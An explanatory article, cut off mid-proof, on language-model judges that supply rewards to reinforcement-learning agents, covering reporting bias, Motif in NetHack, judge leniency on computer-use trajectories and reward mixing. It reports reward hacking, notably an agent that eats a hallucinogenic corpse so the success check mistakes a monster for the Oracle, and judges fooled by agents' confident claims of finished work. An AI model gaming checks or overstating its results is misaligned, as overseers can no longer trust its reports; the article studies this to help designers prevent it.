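# Correcting language-model rewards that overvalue dramatic or easily described behavior

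## How a language model's judgment becomes a reward, and how the skew enters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to maximize the total reward. The designer decides where the rewards come from, and in recent years some designers have used a language model that reads a short description of what the agent did and judges how good it was.

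A language-model judge provides a lot of knowledge for little work. But it learned from writing, and people write about fights and discoveries far more readily than about keeping a fire going. It can therefore score behavior too highly when that behavior is dramatic or easy to put into words. To correct this, designers can mix the scores with a reward that the environment computes itself, make the judge list unstated prerequisites, ask it what would have happened otherwise, rescale its scores by how often events occur, or have people check a sample. Whether any of these helps depends on how the error arises.

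### Why designers ask a language model

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The rewards are the only statement of the designer's wishes in this calculation, so an agent rewarded for the wrong behavior gets good at that behavior. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, puts this point strongly, saying that the reward function dictates the policy's behavior.

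*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) explains why writing a good reward by hand is hard. A reward of 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, but an agent that has never solved the task gets only zeros and has almost nothing to learn from. Designers can add smaller rewards for progress, but they then have to work out what counts as progress for every new task.

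People can recognize some qualities that they can't easily write as an equation. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, give the example of a "versatile" negotiator. They used GPT-3 to judge the agent's behavior instead. The prompt contained a description of the task, a few examples or a phrase expressing the user's goal, a text record of what the agent had just done, and a question about whether the record matched what the user wanted. A small program converted the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

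Kwon and colleagues ran one of their tests on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. The judge could learn a user's idea of an unfair offer from a single example with a short explanation. When they removed the explanation, the accuracy of the judge's labels fell by about 32% on average, and the accuracy of the agents trained on those labels fell by about 29%, so the judge's mistakes mostly carried over to the agents.

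A language model can also fill other roles in the loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a setup in which the same model, under three different prompts, chooses the actions, simulates the environment and, as the judge, gives the reward.

### From captions to rewards: the example of Motif

Kwon's judge read whole episodes, which becomes impractical when an episode runs to thousands of steps. Asking about every step is also impractical because training can take billions of them. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems by asking the language model about a sample of events and training a small, fast network to imitate its answers. Many later systems copy or adapt this pipeline, which was built for NetHack, a difficult dungeon game in which the player explores, fights monsters and collects things on levels newly generated for each game.

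The pipeline starts from captions, short texts that describe a state or an event. NetHack supplies its own captions by printing messages such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens." on some screens. Klissarov and colleagues recorded an existing NetHack agent at many stages of its training and kept about ten million screens. From these they drew 500,000 pairs and gave the two messages of each pair to Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. They prompted the model to summarize its knowledge of NetHack, analyze both messages, and then name the better one or answer "None". They did not give the model the screens or the actions that led to them.

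Asking a language model to compare states helps with a weakness of direct scoring. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the wider field, a model that scores states directly may detect success reliably, but it often can't make the fine distinctions needed to rank a state among all the alternatives. Letting the model answer "None" also keeps some random guesses out of the data.

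Next comes the reward model, a small network that reads a message and outputs a number r. It has to turn 500,000 verdicts of the form "this one is better" into a single scale, and it does so with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. For two events A and B, the probability that the judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted probability of being the judge's choice. The option with the higher reward has a 73% probability if the gap is 1 and 88% if the gap is 2. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the judge's choices as closely as possible, with a "None" counted as half a vote for each option.

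Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the result of this formula, because the constant cancels. Only the gap between two rewards matters, and it reflects how consistently the judge picks one event over the other. If the judge prefers killing a monster to opening a door nine times out of ten, the fitted gap is about 2.2, regardless of how much more the kill helps the player, or whether it helps at all.

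In the last phase the agent plays the game and learns from the fitted rewards. Klissarov and colleagues first rescaled these to a common range, set the lower half of them to zero to suppress noise, and divided the rest by a factor that grows each time a message recurs within an episode. The agent then maximizes a weighted sum,

total reward = α₁ × (reward from the judge) + α₂ × (reward from the game)

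and α₂ may be zero. The approach works, in the sense that agents with α₂ = 0 reached higher game scores than agents that trained on the game score itself. Whatever is wrong with a judge's rewards, they're far from useless.

### Reporting bias

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often text mentions them. They were writing for researchers who mined facts from text and tended to assume that whatever people often write about is common. In roughly a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. They also found "won the race" more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

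Gordon and Van Durme trace reporting bias to two habits. Speakers leave out what the listener can fill in, including ordinary preconditions and some consequences, so nobody writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it". Speakers also pick topics that interest people, which makes exceptions overrepresented in text. Gordon and Van Durme see some value in this bias, since a preference for the notable can steer a reasoning system toward conclusions that are likely to matter. For this reason, a judge that favors striking events will often be right, and it does harm only when the striking event isn't the useful one.

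Small language models reproduced the bias and in places made it worse. Shwartz and Choi (2020) found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that models such as BERT and GPT-2 rated rare events like dying as even more frequent than their inflated counts in text would suggest. Colors show a similar bias in text. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found in *The World of an Octopus* that books mention green bananas more than four times as often as yellow ones. Larger models have overcome part of the bias, at least for the colors of objects. For objects with one typical color, counting words in books gives the right answer 44% of the time. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) report in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that small models did no better, while the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM passed 80% when given five worked examples.

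All of these models are old by now. But while some text somewhere states the color of a banana, hardly anyone writes down how much an uneventful step contributed to a later success, so that is probably harder to learn by reading more. The kind of question also matters. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models on pairs of sentences. The models almost always rated possible events above impossible ones, but were less consistent in telling likely events from unlikely ones, which is mostly what a judge of behavior needs to do.

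### Where the skew enters

The skew most obviously enters through the judge's training text. Gordon and Van Durme counted words and said nothing about rewards, so applying their findings to rewards is an inference, though a small one. To rate how good an event is, the judge has to estimate what usually follows from it. If winners write up their races and losers don't, the text makes racing look like a better way to win than it is. The same goes for any bold act whose failures made dull stories or no stories. The text has the opposite effect on maintenance, which succeeds so regularly that nobody credits it.

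Captions are a separate source of skew, which would exist even if the judge had perfect knowledge. In NetHack, messages appear on only about 10% to 20% of screens. An agent that waits for its health to recover, or keeps its distance from something dangerous, may go many turns without producing a message. When Klissarov and colleagues gave their judge an empty message and "It's solid stone.", it answered "None" and remarked that neither gave much information about progress. That answer is sensible, but it means that a step that produces no message cannot earn a preference, however useful it is. They also noticed that the judge had some general bias toward longer messages, which directly rewards easily described behavior.

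The later system by Zheng and colleagues labels captions while the agent trains, so it needs no recordings in advance. With a small judge running on a single processor, it labels at most 0.04% of the agent's observations. In the simplest version, a caption the judge has not yet labeled receives a reward of zero.

Replacing the game's messages with written descriptions of images doesn't close this gap by itself. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the ordinary instructions of a well-known image collection, people mentioned that something was absent or not the case in 2% of captions, and what came before or after in 2%. When explicitly asked for such details, they included them in 52% and 44% of captions, respectively. Asking for longer captions only led people to write more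 of what they would have mentioned anyway. Captions that GPT-4 wrote for a training set had the same kind of gap. These omissions make it harder to judge behavior from descriptions, because much useful work consists of something not happening, or of an early step whose benefit comes after a later one.

The third way skew enters is through the prompt, which the designer writes. Motif's default prompt included a sentence instructing the judge to prefer agents that raise the game score, for example by killing monsters, picking up gold or taking the stairs to a deeper level. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) keeps this wording in its NetHack prompts. The sentence is accurate advice about the score, and agents did well without it but clearly better with it. However, its examples are all discrete events that the game announces in a message,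 and it doesn't mention caution or preparation.

A sentence in the judge's prompt about which behavior to prefer can change the reward substantially. When Klissarov and colleagues told the judge to prefer agents that engage in combat, the agents trained on its judgments killed about 150% more monsters than agents trained with a prompt that lacked this instruction. The reward model also favored a message about attacking the player's own dog, whereas with the default prompt it had ranked messages about harming pets near the bottom.

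These sources of skew need different fixes. A more capable judge may well compensate for lopsided training text, but it can't do much about a step with no caption, and there is little reason to expect it to ignore the examples in its instructions.

### What kind of error this is

Salience skew is a systematic error by which model scores overvalue dramatic or describable behavior relative to what that behavior really contributes. The size and direction of the error depend on the *kind* of event. One way to write this is

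score = real contribution + offset + skew(kind of event) + noise

where the offset is the same for all events and the noise averages zero.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent must survive a cold night in the woods and has time before dark either to kill a wolf that prowls nearby or to feed the fire. The judge gives killing the wolf a model score of 0.9 and feeding the fire 0.3. But the agent survives 20% of the time if it kills the wolf and 80% of the time if it feeds the fire. An agent that maximizes the model score will therefore go after the wolf every evening and survive a quarter as often as it could.

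Suppose a perfect judge would score each job by its survival rate, 0.2 for the wolf and 0.8 for the fire. If the real judge's only fault were noise, its scores would scatter around these two values. Even if a single score were typically off by 0.3, the average over 10,000 nights would be off by about 0.003, and the agent would learn to feed the fire. Noise makes training slower and more expensive, but it averages out with enough data.

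A uniform offset does even less damage here. Add 0.1 to both perfect scores and the fire still leads, 0.9 to 0.3. A pipeline that works from comparisons wouldn't register the change at all, since the constant cancels in the formula. (Offsets are not always harmless. If one course of action produces more scored steps than another, a bonus on every step pays the agent for dawdling.)

The judge's actual score for the wolf is 0.7 too high and its score for the fire is 0.5 too low, an average error of +0.1. Subtracting that offset from both scores leaves the wolf at 0.8 and the fire at 0.2, the reverse of their correct values. The remaining errors, +0.6 for the wolf and −0.6 for the fire, are the skew. More nights of training don't shrink it, and they strengthen the agent's preference for the wrong job. A threshold like Motif's, which zeroes the lower half of the rewards, would remove the little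 that the fire earned.

The ground truth in this example is whether the agent is alive at dawn. When the agent kills the wolf and then freezes, the 0.9 is a false positive reward, meaning a reward for behavior that did not achieve what the designer wanted. If the environment logs nothing when the agent puts wood on the fire, the agent can survive the night because of the fire but earn no reward for tending it, which is a false negative reward.

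Any of the three routes could have produced the 0.9 and the 0.3. The judge may have been trained on many stories in which the hero kills the wolf and lives. The caption for the fire may have said only "You add wood", with no mention of the cold. Or the designer may have written "for instance by fighting off predators" into the prompt. The designer can't tell which from the two numbers alone, and after a wrong guess can spend a long time rewording the prompt when the captions are the problem.

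## What has been measured of the skew in rewards for agents

The example of the wolf and the fire is invented. Studies of real judges have mostly measured how often a judge accepts failed work that the agent describes as finished. There is little evidence on whether judges overvalue drama itself, and much of the argument that they do is still inferred from reporting bias.

### The messages that Motif's judge preferred

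Klissarov and colleagues ranked NetHack messages by the reward that Motif's reward model gave them, and published about twenty from the top and slightly fewer from the bottom. The top group begins with "The door opens." and includes messages about moving a boulder, going down the stairs and finding a hidden passage. Four others announce the killing of a cave spider, a newt, a grid bug and a gecko, which are among the weakest monsters in the game. The bottom group includes messages about harming pets, messages about mistyped commands, and "You collapse under your load."

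The judge ranked that collapse near the bottom. Near the top it ranked "You feel healthy!" and two offers of a corpse to eat, and eating keeps a NetHack player from starving. A simple preference for drama would not produce these rankings. But the judge also ranked killing a newt about as high as the stairs to the next level. Killing a newt hardly advances the game, so that ranking looks like salience skew.

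The kills, gold and stairs in the top group may rank high because the default prompt gives them as examples of good play. Only the doors, boulders and hidden passages are not among its examples. Ranking the messages again with those examples removed would test this. Klissarov and colleagues trained a reward model without the examples, but they used its ranking only as a baseline for other prompts, listing the messages that rose most under each.

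Those lists weakly suggest that the judge ranked kills and descents highly even without a prompt that favored them. When the prompt favored combat, messages about hits, misses and bites rose, but no kill is on the list. When it favored going down the dungeon, no descent is on the list either. Those messages may have been so near the top already that they couldn't rise far.

The preference for longer messages is even weaker evidence. Klissarov and colleagues warned that it might make the rewards worse but did not quantify it, and the top group also includes the short message "It's a wall."

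Other results limit how large the skew in Motif can be. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on a reward of 1 for every message, and it performed worse than Motif, so the judge's rewards were more than a bonus for events that the game happens to describe. The agent trained on the game score rushed down to levels it wasn't ready for, and it died sooner than the agent trained only on the judge's rewards.

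*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* compares rewards of the same type with a value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state onward. The judge's rewards correlated with value more strongly than the environment reward did, and the correlation grew as the agent used to compute the value function improved. So the judge usually rewards states that lead to more reward later. But a correlation over all states can be high even if the judge badly overvalues a few kinds of events, and an agent in training is good at finding those.

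### Failed work that reads like success

Much larger measurements exist for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges on 1,019 trajectories that people had labeled as successes or failures. Each judge received the task, the agent's written reasoning and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots, then decided whether the agent had completed the task.

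The table shows the two kinds of error separately for five of the judges. The hard cases are 284 trajectories, 70% of them failures. Sun and colleagues took these cases mostly from trajectories on which their human labelers had disagreed.

| Judge | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Accuracy on hard cases | Hard failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 69.7% | 30.3% |
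| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 67.3% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 27.0% | 63.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 39.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 31.1% | 98.5% |

On the hard cases, the best judge, Opus 4.8, was right no more often than a judge that always answers "failure". This comparison slightly understates its ability, because it recognized about 70% of the successes as well as 70% of the failures. The average accuracy of the 27 judges was 52%, and the weakest accepted nearly every hard failure as a success.

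Across all judges and the full set, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. The data explain a little of this. Since 57% of the trajectories are failures, a judge that erred equally often in both directions would make 1.3 wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. The rest is leniency. For the strongest judges the ratio is about two to one, and GPT-5.2 leans the other way. (Sun and colleagues write that accepting an unfinished task accounts for at least 48% of every judge's mistakes, which is hard to square with GPT-5.2's figures.)

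The best language-model judges are much less lenient than the others, so leniency is avoidable. Stronger models have come out since these results appeared in July 2026, and they probably do better. But training needs many judgments. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest run with 51,200 judgments would cost about $4,000 with Opus 4.8. That pushes designers toward cheaper models, which tend to be more lenient.

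These errors are more like a skew than like noise. A majority vote among three top judges beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point, because judges tend to fail on the same trajectories. The judges were also lenient even though their prompt warned that the agent's history might incorrectly claim success.

To find out what the verdicts depend on, Sun and colleagues changed the input and counted how many verdicts changed with it:

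- Removing all of the agent's text, both reasoning and actions, changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points.
- Removing only the reasoning changed 11.6% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.
- Changing which screenshots the judge saw changed 5–7% and moved accuracy by less than half a point.
- Running the same judge again on the same input, with some randomness in its answers, changed 6–9%.

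The choice of screenshots therefore mattered no more than chance. (The judge always had at least one, so this doesn't mean that it could do without them.)

When the judges had to work without any of the text, about 15% of verdicts went from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right, so the text is mostly real evidence. On websites, for example, it records what the agent typed, which the last screenshots may no longer show. When the judges had to work without only the agent's reasoning, the figures were about 7% and 5%. The agent's explanation of its own behavior therefore misled the judges almost as often as it helped them, although part of both figures is noise.

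Sun and colleagues conclude that judges are lenient because they rely on the agent's narrative, so a confident closing claim can fool them. This is plausible and fits their finding that, on the hard cases, judges caught planning errors, which are visible in the agent's text, more easily than errors in reading the screen or clicking on it. But they didn't edit the closing claim while leaving everything else unchanged, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the narrative causes the leniency.

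Judges were also bad at noticing side effects. For the successful runs, Sun and colleagues asked whether the agent had done anything beyond the task, such as briefly archiving an email. The judges gave the top rating almost regardless of whether it had. GPT-5.5 did best among the strong judges, with an average accuracy of 58.7% across the two possible ratings. A judge that always gave the same rating would get 50%. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results to side effects being hard to detect from the record.

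### Well told is not the same as dramatic

These judges overvalue behavior that the agent describes well, even if the behavior is not dramatic. For example, an agent might write "Done, the invoice is saved" when it has saved nothing.

The two errors are related, since in both cases the judge responds to a description more than to what happened. But a judge that relies on good accounts will accept a failed run with a confident ending, however dull the task, while one that overvalues drama will score the wolf hunt too highly even when the caption is accurate and complete. The trajectories of Sun and colleagues can reveal only the first error, because each verdict covers a whole task and the design doesn't make some runs more exciting than others.

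No published experiment seems to have varied how dramatic an event is while holding its value fixed, though one wouldn't be hard to run. An experimenter could take pairs of NetHack events that raise the player's chance of survival equally over many games, one violent and the other routine, and write captions of the same length for both. If the judge picked the violent event reliably more than half the time, that would indicate a preference for drama. Giving the judge a terse and a full caption of the same event would separately measure any preference for fuller descriptions. Until someone does this, the claim that judges overvalue drama in particular rests on the reporting bias in their training text and on Motif's confounded list.

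### Why false positive rewards do more damage

A judge that is too lenient is more worrying than one that is too harsh. In the wolf and fire example, if the designer corrects only the wolf's score, from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent chooses the fire, which scores 0.3. Correcting only the fire's score, from 0.3 to 0.8, doesn't help, because the agent still hunts the wolf for 0.9. Other numbers could reverse this result, but there is a general reason to worry more about leniency. An agent seeks out rewards, so it collects an undeserved one again and again, whereas if a reward is missing, it can still follow whatever other guidance it has.

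Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested this with an older kind of judge based on CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers. The reward was higher when the numbers for the agent's recent screens were closer to those for an instruction such as "climb down the middle ladder".

Huang and colleagues first gave the judge pairs of trajectories and instructions that should have scored low. They played trajectories backward, put "do not" in front of instructions, swapped the order of two subtasks, or cut one of them off. The scores stayed high, even though the team had used similar pairs as negative examples when fine-tuning the models. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which the agent must fetch a key and leave the room, the judge gave rewards across large parts of the screen, including for falling off cliffs.

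They then compared agents trained on these rewards with a novelty-seeking agent, which ignores the instructions and gets extra reward for observations unlike its earlier ones. In Minigrid, a set of simple grid worlds, the novelty-seeking agent scored 55.5 and an agent with only the environment reward scored 24.9. Agents with two versions of the CLIP reward scored 12.4 and 19.4, both lower than the agent with only the environment reward.

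Testing the judge beforehand gave little indication that its agent would do poorly. In Crafter, a survival game, one version of the judge was right about 98% of the time when it accepted a test pair, but its agent scored 10.8, while an agent with no judge scored 16.8. Part of that gap arose because the instructions were a fixed list that did not cover zombie attacks.

CLIP's rewards contain both false positives and false negatives, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of false positives. To isolate it, Huang and colleagues simulated a judge with access to the game's internal state. One variant withheld a tenth of the subgoal rewards. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at other places, spread over a tenth of the map. The second variant did more damage, though the comparison isn't quite even because the two errors differ in size.

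A further experiment in Montezuma's Revenge is more convincing. With a novelty reward and no instruction rewards, the agent reached the goal in every run. Adding perfect instruction rewards left its success at 100% and perhaps sped up learning a little. When the simulated judge also gave small rewards for coming close to a subgoal, success fell to 73%. When it rewarded subgoals in any order, success fell to 17%, because the agent kept walking toward the exit without the key. The agent with no instruction rewards is the extreme case of false negatives, since it received none of the rewards it should have, yet it performed almost as well as the agent with perfect ones.

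Huang and colleagues, who propose a more sparing reward called BiMI, acknowledge that their games may exaggerate the harm. The environment reward in these games is extremely rare, so it does little to correct a misled agent.

### Reward errors that do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out mathematically which wrong rewards matter under policy gradient, a widely used family of training methods. In their simplest setting, the policy chooses one of several outputs, and each output has a number that determines how often the policy chooses it. Training changes that number at the rate

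push on an output = (its current probability) × (its reward − the current average reward)

Training makes an output more likely only if its reward is above average, and does so quickly only if the policy already produces that output often. A wrong reward that is below average therefore does no damage unless the output is really the best one, and a wrong reward for an output the policy almost never produces has hardly any effect.

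The harmful errors include rewarding a bad output more than the best output. A less obvious one is giving a middling reward to a bad output that the policy already produces more often than the best output.

Under the same formula, even a correct reward can slow learning. Suppose that the best output earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the policy starts out producing the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time. The average reward is −0.44. The push on the best output is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, and on the mediocre one 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37. The policy therefore moves toward the mediocre output 26 times as fast, and once it produces little else, learning nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. A false negative reward helps in this case, because scoring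 the mediocre output too low avoids the delay.

They found the same pattern when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that met both could get it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

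This agrees with Huang and colleagues better than it may seem to. Their small rewards for near misses were middling rewards for behavior that the agent stumbled on early and often, which is the subtler of the two harmful cases. The harm from salience skew depends largely on how often the agent already does the dramatic thing. Rewarding dragon kills too much does little harm while the agent never manages one, but rewarding newt kills too much can hold it back, because it kills newts all the time. Rewarding the agent too little for tending the fire is also harmful, because that is the best thing it can do. These conclusions are extrapolations, since the proofs cover a single choice and an agent in a game makes thousands.

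Shang and colleagues also tried to predict which reward models would train language models well. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors that were probably harmless, and tested it on 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A judge's accuracy on a benchmark, even 89.7%, is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent trained on its verdicts will do.

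## Combining model scores with the environment's own reward

A judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of how agents trained on its rewards will behave, so it helps to have a source of reward that doesn't depend on descriptions. Many environments supply one, such as a game's score or the results of a program's tests. This reward has no bias toward drama, but it is often rare or incomplete.

The usual way to combine the judge's score with the environment's reward is to add them. A less common way is to reward the agent for changes in the judge's score instead of the score itself. Done correctly, this stops the judge's bias toward dramatic or easily described behavior from affecting which policy is best, but it also discards any information in the score that the environment's reward leaves out.

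### How much weight the environment needs

In the wolf-and-fire example, let the environment pay 1 if the agent is alive at dawn and 0 otherwise. On average it then pays 0.2 to an agent that kills the wolf and 0.8 to one that feeds the fire, while the judge pays 0.9 and 0.3. With a weight of α₁ on the model score and α₂ on the environment reward, the totals are

wolf: 0.9α₁ + 0.2α₂

fire: 0.3α₁ + 0.8α₂

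The fire has the higher combined reward if 0.6α₂ is greater than 0.6α₁, which means the environment weight α₂ must exceed the model weight α₁. But suppose that three wolves are nearby, that the agent has time to kill them all before dark, and that its chance of surviving without a fire is still 20%. The judge then gives the hunt a total of 2.7, and the fire has the higher combined reward only if the environment weight is more than four times the model weight. With ten wolves, it has to be more than 14.5 times as large.

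A fixed weight on the environment's reward fails here because the judge rewards every wolf kill, while the environment rewards survival only once. The agent also hunts more efficiently as it trains, so a weight that was large enough in a short test may be too small later. Motif divides rewards by event counts, which limits the problem only partly because killing a newt and killing a gecko produce different messages with separate counts.

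Putting a very large weight on the environment reward doesn't solve the problem either. As the weight grows, training gets closer to using the environment reward alone, and if that worked well, the designer wouldn't need a judge.

### Mixing rewards in NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues gave the judge's reward a weight of 0.1 in all their main experiments. They gave the environment reward a weight of 0.1 when it was the game score, and 10 when it was a single rare reward for reaching a goal. The game score and the judge's rewards come in different units, so equal weights don't guarantee equal influence.

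The agent trained with both rewards got the highest game score, beating even the agent trained with only the judge's rewards. It combined the habits that each reward taught, going deeper and collecting more gold with the fighting skills that the judge's rewards encouraged. It also died sooner than the judge-only agent.

When Klissarov and colleagues raised the weight on the game score above 0.1, performance tended to fall, until the agent did no better than one trained on the game score alone. In the wolf-and-fire example, raising this weight can only help, because the agent chooses between two options with known results. A NetHack agent first has to discover how to play well, and when trained on the game score alone, it learned to rush downstairs unprepared. The weight that best corrects a skew in the model's scores may therefore be too high for the agent to learn well.

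The judge was necessary for tasks with rare rewards. In two of them, the environment gave a reward of 50 only when the agent reached the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents with only this reward never succeeded, and neither did agents with an added reward for novelty. Agents with the judge's rewards made real progress, and they made more when they also received the environment's reward.

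The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. Success again gave a reward of 50, which was multiplied by a weight of 10 to make 500. A message that the judge scored highly typically added a few tenths at most, so no plausible skew in the judge's scores could outweigh the reward for success. The agent trained with both rewards succeeded in about 30% of episodes, on a task where nobody had reported meaningful progress without human demonstrations.

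But the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed the mold and ate it. Monsters look like other creatures to a hallucinating player, so the agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it. If the agent survived until the monster looked like the Oracle, it received the reward, because the program that detected success checked only how the nearby character appeared.

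Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", since neither reward on its own had led to the trick. The judge's rewards taught the agent to fight and to stay alive long enough for the trick. They may also have taught it to eat corpses, because two messages offering a corpse to eat are among those the judge preferred most, but Klissarov and colleagues did not test this.

One of the two changes tested was a rewording of the judge's prompt that barely changed its meaning. For example, the new prompt said "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the judge to comment on its uncertainty. The agent trained on the new preferences went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference on the game score. It seems that when success is narrowly defined, small shifts in the judge's preferences can decide which route the agent discovers,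 and that nobody could have predicted the route by reading the two prompts.

In the other, they changed the task so that success counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. The agent with both rewards still solved it, though less often. This fix is better because it removes the loophole, while the rewording only happened to steer the agent away from it.

ONI, the system that Zheng and colleagues built to label captions during training, uses the same kind of sum. In the two versions where the judge labels each caption as helpful or unhelpful, they gave the model score a weight of 0.1 when the environment reward was the game score, and 0.4 or 0.5 when the environment reward was rare. A larger weight on the model score worked better on the tasks with rare rewards. That makes sense for learning, but designers then rely most on the judge in the tasks where the environment reward can do least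 to correct it.

The best version of ONI matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, which Zheng and colleagues left unrepaired. It did so without Motif's advance recordings, which came from an agent trained on the game score. (Even the Motif agents that never received the game score as a reward therefore depended on it indirectly.)

One of Zheng and colleagues' baselines scored each message by how similar its words were to those of a sentence about killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs. This reward could not distinguish "collect gold but do not kill monsters" from the reverse. Yet with the same division by event counts, it came close to Motif and ONI on these tasks. If a reward based on word similarity can do so well when added to the environment's own reward, then a good result from such a sum is little evidence that the judge's scores are free of skew.

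### When a judge makes a good agent worse

The Montezuma's Revenge results showing how much false positive rewards can hurt came from simulated judges. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) also tested a trained judge in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, an earlier paper from the same group as *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They trained a network on 5,000 labeled clips of the game to recognize whether the agent's play matched a written instruction, and gave its output the same weight as the environment reward.

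Adding this judge cut the success rate of a novelty-seeking agent from 100% to 16.7%. But language rewards did help a weaker agent that had no novelty reward. That agent failed on its own in all three rooms that Huang and colleagues tried, but found some solutions with language rewards. They suspect that earlier studies reported benefits because those studies compared against weak agents.

They blame the harm on rewards for behavior that only partly matches an instruction. An instruction such as "cut down the tree" names both an action and an object, and a network that scores the degree of match tends to give some reward when only one of them is right.

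Even a reward for exact matches mildly favors behavior that is easy to describe, because it makes a route in the instructions more attractive than an equally good one that nobody wrote down. For example, the instructions told the agent to climb down a ladder, while the novelty-seeking agent found that it could jump off the cliff instead.

These results are consistent with those from NetHack. There, novelty rewards brought almost no benefit, so the judge's knowledge gave the agent guidance it lacked. In Montezuma's Revenge, the novelty-seeking agent already succeeded every time, so a judge could at best make it learn faster, as happened in the easiest room. Before adding a judge, a designer should test how well a good agent performs without one.

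### Reward flooding

Some designers have a language model write the reward function as code instead of scoring behavior. Repeatable events cause the same problem in these reward functions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward flooding" for small rewards on every step that together outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

A clear example comes from DoorKey-8×8, a Minigrid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave 0.02 for each step forward, so fifty steps added up to 1, the most Minigrid gives for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

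To find and correct such failures, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on each new reward function for 500 episodes and compared its average reward with its success rate. If the reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, they told the language model that the agent was probably collecting rewards without finishing the task, and asked for a revision. They allowed up to three rounds, then trained an agent in full. The table gives that agent's average success rate on DoorKey-8×8, along with the rates for variants that left out parts of the feedback.

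| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Environment reward only | 2.3% |
| Code from a single attempt | 58.3% |
| Revised after seeing only the results | 68.6% |
| Revised with the results and a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% |
| Revised with the results, the list and a diagnosis | 97.6% |
| Code written by a person | 100% |

Single attempts averaged 58.3%, but most functions worked either almost perfectly or hardly at all. The differences between neighboring rows for the three kinds of revision are too uncertain to show what each component adds.

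A stricter comparison makes the diagnosis look less important. Wang and colleagues gave three language models the list of mistakes and a complete description of the environment from the start. Single attempts then averaged between 79% and 99.5% on the same task, and revision brought no statistically reliable further gain. Warning the model in advance about rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly may provide most of the benefit.

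The diagnosis also needs a true measure of success. When Wang and colleagues applied it to simulated running and hopping, which have no finish line, the recorded success rate was always zero, so the warning appeared in every round and the language model deleted useful parts of its reward in response. In some environments, nothing helped. In LavaGap, for example, where the agent must get past lava, it succeeded 64.4% of the time with the environment reward alone and 54.4% with the revised code.

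### Paying for changes in potential

Instead of looking for flooding after the fact, a designer can choose a form of extra reward that makes it impossible to profit from going in circles. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. It attaches a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

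F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the environment reward. The judge's score for a state can serve as the potential. The agent then earns something by reaching a state that the judge rates highly, and has to give it back on leaving.

The proof that this is safe takes a few lines. In an episode of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the extra rewards add up to

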